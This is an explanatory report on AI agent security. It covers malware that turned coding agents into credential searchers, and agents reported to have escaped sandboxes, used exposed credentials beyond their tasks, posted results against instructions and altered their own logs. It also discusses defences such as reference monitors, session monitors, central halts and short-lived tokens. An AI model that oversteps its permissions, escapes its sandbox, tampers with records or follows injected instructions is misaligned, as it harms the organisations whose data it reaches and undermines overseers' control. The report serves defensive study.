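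StepSecurity, a security company, called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools in this way. The coding agents had become confused deputies. Developers had installed them and given them access to their machines, and the attackers' script sent the agents requests that looked like they came from those developers.

Unlike the GitHub workflow, this deputy gave the attackers no new rights, because the script already ran with the developer's rights and could have searched the same files itself. The AI agents mainly gave the attackers a flexible search that was harder to recognise as malicious. Coding agents routinely search through files, and the script asked only for a list of file locations, which it then used to copy the files.

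In practice, the AI search worked badly. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by a cloud security company, examined data from more than a thousand victims and found problems at every stage:

- About half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools installed, and some of those tools were not set up properly.
- Claude refused the request almost a quarter of the time. Gemini refused less often, but in almost a quarter of cases its default settings kept it from searching outside its working folder.
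- In many other cases the tool searched only the folder that contained Nx itself and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid passwords and keys in the 20,000 files the search turned up, compared with more than 2,000 leaked in the whole attack. If the two counts are comparable, the AI agents contributed less than 5 percent of the working credentials, and the part of the script that didn't use AI did most of the harm.

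The attackers seem to have been experimenting, since they used at least three versions of the request during the evening. One version presented the search as an authorised security test, which backfired when the AI tools refused some of these requests. The refusals show an advantage of a deputy that can judge what it is asked to do over a stolen token, like those from Drift, which works for anyone who holds it.

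### What happened after the packages were gone

Removing the packages from npm stopped new downloads but didn't help developers who had already installed them. Wiz's earlier report, *s1ngularity* (2025), warned that the malicious code could still run on those developers' machines.

The stolen data was a more urgent problem. The new public repositories contained credentials from more than 1,700 users, in an encoding that anyone could easily reverse. GitHub began hiding the repositories at 5:05 am on 27 August, about ten and a half hours after the first malicious release. Until then, anyone searching GitHub could have copied the contents.

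Publishing the data this way helped disguise the theft. The data went from the developer's own account to a site that developers use every day, so the traffic did not stand out. The attackers also did not need to run a server that investigators could trace. Because the repositories belonged to individual users, employers often had no record of them in their logs.

The Nx team posted messages in the leaked repositories to alert their owners, but these did not necessarily reach security staff at the companies whose credentials had leaked. Wiz contacted more than 50 badly affected organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known about the leak. GitHub's removal of the repositories may also have made it harder for some victims to see what had leaked. The advisory told users who could no longer find their repository to ask GitHub for a copy of its contents.

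Taking down the repositories did not revoke the tokens in them. More than a day later, on the morning of 28 August, almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked, and on the evening of the 29th almost 80 percent did. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and by the evening of the 30th only about 5 percent still worked.

By that time someone had used the tokens for a second attack. At 6 pm UTC on 28 August, about 36 hours after the Nx team published its advisory, Wiz reported that an attacker was making victims' private repositories public. The attack exposed more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, and these repositories contained thousands more valid credentials. On 31 August, another attack exposed more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

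The second wave was therefore partly preventable. A developer who followed the advisory and replaced the leaked tokens on 27 August would probably have escaped it, even though the first theft could not be undone. But this depended on each victim hearing of the attack and knowing what to do. GitHub could revoke most of the tokens at once, and its mass revocation was far more effective than the warnings. If it had come two days earlier, it could have prevented most of the damage from the second wave.

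### Credentials that keep working

Some of the stolen credentials still worked after these measures. Wiz found that almost 100 of the leaked npm tokens, over 40 percent, were still valid when it published its analysis. Datadog Security Labs reports that the attackers behind Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program that spread through npm packages on 16 September, broke into more projects using tokens that nobody had replaced after the Nx theft. It adds that the same group is believed to be responsible for both attacks.

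One stolen credential can also lead to much wider access. Google Cloud describes a victim of the malware in the Nx packages, which Google calls QUIETVAULT. The attackers exploited the trust between the victim's automated software pipeline and its AWS account, and gained full administrator rights over that account in less than 72 hours. By then, neither npm nor the Nx team could stop them.

These attacks, like the Drift theft, relied on standing access, meaning permission that stays valid even when there is no task to do. Drift needed to read a company's Salesforce records only while handling an enquiry, but its tokens worked at any time and from any machine. The Nx team needed its publishing token only for the few minutes it took to release a new version, but an attacker could use it on a Tuesday evening when no release was planned.

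The Nx team has since stopped using such tokens. Its packages must now come from its own publishing system, through a direct connection between GitHub and npm, and a person must approve each release. These limits suit a project that publishes occasionally, but they are harder to apply to a chat agent that has to work at night, when no one is there to approve each request.

### India's warning about agents that nobody noticed

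In the 2025 attacks, people stole credentials from an agent's supplier and from developers' machines. In the cases that India's computer emergency response team (CERT-In) made public on 15 October 2026, AI agents found and used credentials that people had left exposed. CERT-In's advisory, rated "critical" in severity, is based partly on voluntary reports from AI companies. Their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during research and testing on the internet and reached the live systems of Indian organisations.

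The agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials and connection settings they found in configuration files and public code, or through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions.

None of the affected organisations detected the access. In every case, the AI company discovered it in an internal review and reported it. Hugging Face did better, since its own staff noticed the break-in and ended it. The difference may be partly because an agent that only reads records with a valid credential leaves fewer signs than hundreds of agents attacking production servers.

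CERT-In does not give the number of organisations or the dates of the access, so the length of the exposure is unknown. It reports that agents found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations. While the first agent went unnoticed, nobody had a reason to replace the credential, so the next agent could use it too.

The figures also don't measure how common such cases are, because they include only companies that searched their records, found something and decided to report it. Criminals who use similar tools won't report themselves, so CERT-In had to look for them. It found attackers using freely available AI hacking tools against Indian organisations for money. In that campaign, the time from first access to final damage fell from days to a few hours. Victims that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered a larger attack within days.

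The weaknesses were ordinary. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) lists keys left in source code, configuration files and the public history of code repositories. The history is easy to overlook, but it preserves earlier versions of files. A key deleted from the current version can still be readable there, so the only reliable fix is to cancel the key.

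Once an AI company tells an organisation that its key was exposed, the organisation can cancel the key so that the next agent cannot use it. Records that earlier agents read may still be in the AI company's transcripts, and the organisation has to rely on the company to find and delete them.

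## Proposals for earlier detection and faster containment

The Indian organisations learned of their exposed keys only when the AI companies told them. Several proposals from 2026 aim to shorten delays like this. Some help an operator notice a compromise sooner, and others stop an agent faster. A few block a harmful action before it happens or make stolen access useless after a short time, so they don't depend on anyone noticing.

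### Limits outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators should treat the language model in an agent as untrusted and enforce limits in the software around it. Operating systems already treat programs this way. For example, a program can open a file only if the operating system allows it.

The main component is a reference monitor, which checks each of the agent's requests against a written policy before anything happens. The design follows five principles from older computer security:

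- **Least privilege.** The agent has only the permissions it needs for its task.
- **Tamper resistance.** The agent can't change the monitor, the policy or anything else that enforces the limits.
- **Complete mediation.** Every request goes through the monitor, including requests that another service makes on the agent's behalf.
- **Secure information flow.** The system keeps track of sensitive data after the agent has read them and stops them from reaching the wrong place.
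- **Human weak link.** The design allows for users who approve a request without understanding it and administrators who make the policy too loose.

A booking company's policy might let its agent send passenger details only to airlines. If a web page tricks the model into trying to send them to anyone else, the monitor blocks the request. This protects the details even if nobody notices the attack, and the blocked request gives the operator an early sign that something is wrong.

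Christodorescu and colleagues compared the principles with eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the coding agent Devin. They classed all eleven as failures of secure information flow and six as failures of least privilege. In one case, hidden text in a code file led Anthropic's Claude Code to read secret keys and send them to an attacker. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command.

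The analysis makes a good case that the principles are relevant, but it doesn't measure how well they work, because nobody repeated the attacks with the proposed defences in place. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who co-wrote the paper, so they may not be typical.

### Why the policy is hard to write

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. An agent's task depends on the user's request and can change during the work. Someone has to turn each request into exact rules, but an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" does not specify which data are sensitive.

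Existing tools can reliably enforce a written policy. But software that translates a user's words into such a policy usually uses a language model to do it and doesn't check the result, which brings back the unreliability the policy was supposed to remove.

Tracking sensitive data is also difficult because a model mixes everything it reads. If an agent has read a passenger file and a weather report, the system can't determine which one influenced the agent's next message, so it has to treat the message as containing passenger data. After a while almost everything counts as sensitive, and the agent can't send anything without being granted an exception.

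### The case for more resistant models

Developers can also train models to refuse harmful instructions, and this has had some success. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and never tried to deliver malicious code in the UK institute's simulations. A resistant model can recognise a bad request that no rule covers, and it doesn't need a separate policy for each task.

Christodorescu and colleagues accept that such training can greatly reduce successful attacks. They object to relying on it alone, because a model may behave differently from one run to the next and persistent attackers have kept finding ways past such defences. Limits set outside the model are also easier to check. If the monitor works properly, removing a permission ensures that the agent can do less than before, which retraining the model does not.

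OpenAI takes a similar view of models still in development. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the company's November report on managing risk. According to this summary, OpenAI thinks it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Alignment becomes more important once staff and customers use a model, because the model then needs access to real systems.

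### Judging the whole sequence

A monitor that checks one request at a time can miss harm that builds up over many permitted steps. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages capacity on a 5G phone network, part of which is for public safety. The agent repeatedly lowers the priority of this part. Each change passes its own check, but together the changes break a rule about how quickly the service must recover.

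Some invented numbers show how a different kind of check could help. Suppose the emergency services have 100 units of capacity and the agent may take away no more than 10 at a time. Their share may fall below 70 units for at most five minutes. The agent takes 10 units at 9:00, 9:01, 9:02 and 9:03, which leaves

**100 − (4 × 10) = 60**

Each step is within the limit of 10. A check that tracks the total raises an alert at 9:03, and the operator has until 9:08 to return at least 10 units. Without it, the operator might find out only when an emergency call fails. The system could also block the fourth step, but that would prevent a short dip that the rules allow.

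This mainly shortens the time to recognise a problem. The operator already had a record of all four steps but nothing that added them up. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues note that typical guards keep no record of earlier steps. Some newer guards do, but people have to write their rules by hand, and each guard covers only one agent. Such a guard would miss the problem if four agents each took 10 units.

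OpenAI built a monitor of this kind after trying out a persistent model internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to improve a public benchmark and post its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public entry on GitHub.

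OpenAI paused the model and added a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the agent and prompt the user to review it, and the user can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small number of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged all the missed ones to be minor, but it gave no figures. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

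### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. To limit the computing power needed, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI doesn't state how much of its computing it monitors, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unclear.

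A company that rents a model from a developer usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it would have to rely on the developer for the first stage or run the more expensive checks on everything.

Reading an agent's reasoning also has limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This would not matter in the 5G example, where the check counts units of capacity, but it matters more when a monitor has to decide whether an agent has a legitimate reason to read a file.

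### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

A short-lived credential limits a theft even if nobody detects it. If a token lasts 15 minutes, a thief who copies it at 9:10 can use it until 9:25 at the latest. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues point to existing standards that add other limits:

- A token can name the service that it is for, so that a token for a customer database doesn't open the email system.
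- A token can work only together with a secret key that the rightful program holds, so that a copy of the token alone is useless.
- A token can carry a signed record of who passed the task to whom, so that a service can see on whose behalf an agent is acting.

Short-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped the thieves in the Drift case, because the thieves also took refresh tokens. Tying the tokens to keys would probably have helped more, since the thieves used the stolen tokens from their own machines. But it would have failed if Salesloft had stored the keys in the same cloud account as the tokens.

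Under these limits, an agent that must keep renewing its access stops working when the service that issues its tokens goes down. The limits also work only if other companies support them. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a protocol for connecting agents, but it leaves such protections optional, so an agent can't assume that the agents it deals with use them.

Operators also need to review permissions they granted long ago. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues describe an email tool for agents, postmark-mcp, that worked properly for fifteen releases, so a check at installation would have found nothing wrong. Then someone added one line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and the tool reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed.

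### Isolation and records that the agent can't alter

Isolation limits what an agent can do before a response comes, though it doesn't speed up the response. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began removing vulnerable shared services from its research systems and reducing standing permissions. It wants to ensure that one break-in is never enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

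OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the training job from the underlying computer, and a network barrier cuts off the whole group of computers. OpenAI reports that these changes have come at great cost and delayed its research. A booking agent couldn't work offline, because it has to reach airlines and payment services.

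Some critics doubt that any barrier can hold a sufficiently capable model, and the July attack seems to support them. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the attack does not show that all barriers fail, because this one was badly built. In their view, OpenAI's package store broke their principles by passing on internet requests that nobody had authorised and letting separate runs write to it and read each other's messages.

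It is difficult to build a good barrier around models in training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its strongest models attack the new training environment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, discovered new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. It is better for a company to find such gaps in a test than during training, but it can't know how many remain.

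When a barrier fails, investigators need records that the agent could not alter. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own records in July. The execution traces of the 1990s were an early attempt to solve a similar problem, in which hosts rather than agents were suspected of misbehaving. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend tamper-proof storage for all of the model's input, because the text that misled an agent may disappear soon afterwards.

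Agents' logs mainly help investigators work out what happened. They take up a lot of storage, and they can contain personal data that privacy law requires companies to keep to a minimum. An agent that has read a hospital's files, for example, leaves a copy of patient data in its log.

### Stopping a job from one place

Stopping agents can be slow if every research team runs its own programs. One OpenAI project used 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, therefore gives a central role to Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping research jobs. It works in four steps:

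1. A monitoring model reads the agent's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or has the job stopped directly.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for more output from the model, the servers that run the model check whether it still has permission.
4. The servers refuse, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

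The whole process takes up to 35 seconds after an order to stop. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay. Because the servers do the checking, the halt works even if a researcher's program has no stop function of its own.

OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the system stops the models if Control Room itself goes down. This is safer, but an ordinary technical fault could then interrupt research across the company.

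A central list of jobs would probably have helped in July, when OpenAI took hours after the alert to begin stopping its tests and days to find every version of the research model still in use. But the 35 seconds cover only the last part of the exposure time, and in a September case that part was a small share of the total.

On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The agent therefore had outside access for up to

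**15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes**

The report doesn't break down the two and a half hours into time spent deciding and time spent stopping the job. OpenAI's rule since August had been to pause an activity if staff couldn't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. If this alert counted as serious, the response took about two hours too long. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

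Even if everyone meets OpenAI's targets, a compromise can last a while. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring first picks up something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide:

**30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes**

An agent can copy a file quickly, so OpenAI automatically stops a training job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. This works well for offline training, where any connection is a mistake, but it would be harder to use for an agent that is supposed to be online.

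A halt also stops only the model's output. Programs that the agent has already started on a server can keep running.

### Cleaning out what the agent has stored

A compromise can also lie dormant in an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) calls a planted rule latent if it changes how the agent will behave in future but stays inactive in ordinary use. For example, an attacker could plant a rule in a booking agent's memory that takes effect only when a certain phrase appears in an email months later. Halting and restarting the agent doesn't remove the rule.

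The operator has to clean every place where the rule might be. Matsuoka's advice differs by location:

| Where the rule may be | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| The model | Replace it with a version known to be good |
| Memory and stored documents | Isolate them and rebuild them from records of known origin |
| Startup instructions and settings | Restore a signed copy from a place the agent can't change |
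| Plugins and other add-ons | Remove them, rebuild the software and replace every credential within reach |
| The current conversation | Clear it and isolate the message that brought the rule in |

If an operator replaces only the model, a harmful rule stored in the agent's memory remains. Exposure continues until the last copy of the rule is deleted, even if the agent has already stopped, so thorough cleaning shortens it. However, cleaning may also remove useful memories unless the operator knows where each one came from.

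It is easier to keep such rules out in the first place. Matsuoka cites AgentWorm, a test on the OpenClaw agent system in which a message made agents save harmful instructions and pass them on. Running the agents in temporary sandboxes stopped the spread, while the most effective written warning only reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning had made agents almost immune, so the value of a warning seems to vary with the model and the attack. A sandbox doesn't depend on the model following a warning. But none of the 82 public configurations examined in AgentWorm had the sandbox turned on.

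### Where the spread can be cut

Matsuoka is mainly concerned with planted rules that cause damage across many agents at once. This requires six conditions. The rule must be present, survive until someone needs it and become active. The agent must have the authority to do harm and a valuable target within reach. The operator must fail to contain the damage and recover from it.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the large-scale damage. A harmful rule may look like ordinary text, so it is hard to be sure that no agent contains one. Matsuoka therefore puts more trust in limits on authority that the model can't override, and in backups that the agents can't reach.

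An operator that can't guarantee any of this has to block the routes by which the rule and its trigger reach many agents. The rule can arrive with a model or add-on that many people install, someone can plant it later in shared memory, or it can pass from agent to agent. Blocking one route is not enough. For example, scanning a model before release doesn't prevent anyone from planting a rule in its memory afterwards.

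Matsuoka uses invented figures to show how a connection between two groups of agents can keep an infection going. One group is networked and can write to shared storage, and the other is more isolated but reads some of what the first group writes. The figures give the average number of agents that each infected agent infects before someone removes it:

| Infected agent | New infections among networked agents | New infections among isolated agents |
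|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

On its own, neither group could sustain the infection, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both less than one. Together they can, because each group keeps reinfecting the other. To test for this, multiply the two figures for infection between the groups. Then take the amount by which each group's own figure falls short of one, and multiply those two amounts. The infection tends to grow if the first product is larger:

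**0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22**

**(1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) = 0.1375**

In this case the number of infected agents eventually grows by about 9 percent with each generation. Matsuoka then assumes that the operator isolates messages, checks imported content, protects settings and removes infected agents faster. With these controls, the number shrinks by about 62 percent per generation.

The operator may not need all of them. Halving only the infections from networked to isolated agents would reduce the first product to 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11, which is below 0.1375, and the infection would die out. An operator who knew the real figures could look for the link that is easiest to weaken.

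However, nobody has such figures for real networks. Researchers have demonstrated the individual parts of the attack, but Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 that combined them all.

### Reporting a compromised agent

A report on a compromised agent usually comes too late to help the victim, but it can help others notice the same problem. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, it should cover what the agent read and changed, which tools it could have used and which it did use, and the chain of people and agents that passed on the task. It should also compare the autonomy the designers intended with the autonomy the agent had. For example, an agent that normally asks for approval may have been running with approvals turned off.

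European law does not yet require this. Article 73 of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but they don't have to report that an attacker has taken over an agent until this causes the kind of harm that the law defines. Other operators may therefore get no warning while there is still time to act. The EU has also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

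Reporting also carries risks. An attacker could target a company just to force it to disclose confidential information, and a compromised agent could falsify the logs a report relies on. Companies may also stay silent to protect their secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and protects people who file reports from punishment.

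According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now has an internal procedure that lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the company's safety advisory group settles any disagreements. This would have given staff a formal way to raise the messages on public wikis, but the decision to publish stays within the company.

Official guidance also supports several of the technical proposals. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's procurement scenario is a good argument for narrower permissions, and its scenario about cleaned-up firewall logs is an argument for keeping logs where agents can't access them.

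The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how to make AI systems controllable from outside. It allows for controllers that aren't people, because people often can't observe or interpret what is happening inside a system quickly enough to intervene. This supports automatic halts, although someone still has to decide when a machine may trigger one.

### How ready the proposals are

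Operators can already use sandboxes and short-lived tokens, but many of the other proposals are still being researched. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, separating instructions from data, writing reliable policies and tracking data through a model are open problems. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues present their proposals as research directions and note that most tests of agents don't specify a policy at all. Without a policy, nobody can measure how often a sequence of individually permitted steps breaks the rules.

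OpenAI has deployed a monitor that checks whole sessions and a central way to halt agents, but the evidence that they work comes from the company. Other operators might struggle to copy them. OpenAI controls its own models and servers, whereas a travel company that rents a model can't block the model's output at the source. It can stop its own agent program and cancel the agent's credentials, which may be enough if it has a list of both.

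### Agents that another company runs

Control Room reaches only OpenAI's research jobs. If an agent has passed part of its task to another company's agent, the second agent can keep working after the first one stops. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent can hand over a task and receive the result without access to the other agent's model, memory or tools. If the second agent passes the task on again, the third can identify only the agent that called it directly and may have no way to detect that the original owner wants it to stop.

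Cancelling a credential can affect more agents than halting a single agent, because a service that checks credentials will refuse the cancelled one no matter who presents it. If a booking company cancels its access to a partner airline's systems, every agent that relied on this access loses it, including agents the company doesn't know about. But this works only for access that the company can withdraw.

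Fast containment doesn't help with information that has already spread. When an OpenAI model posted its benchmark result on GitHub against instructions, OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time. The result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but a password or a malicious instruction could have spread in the same way.
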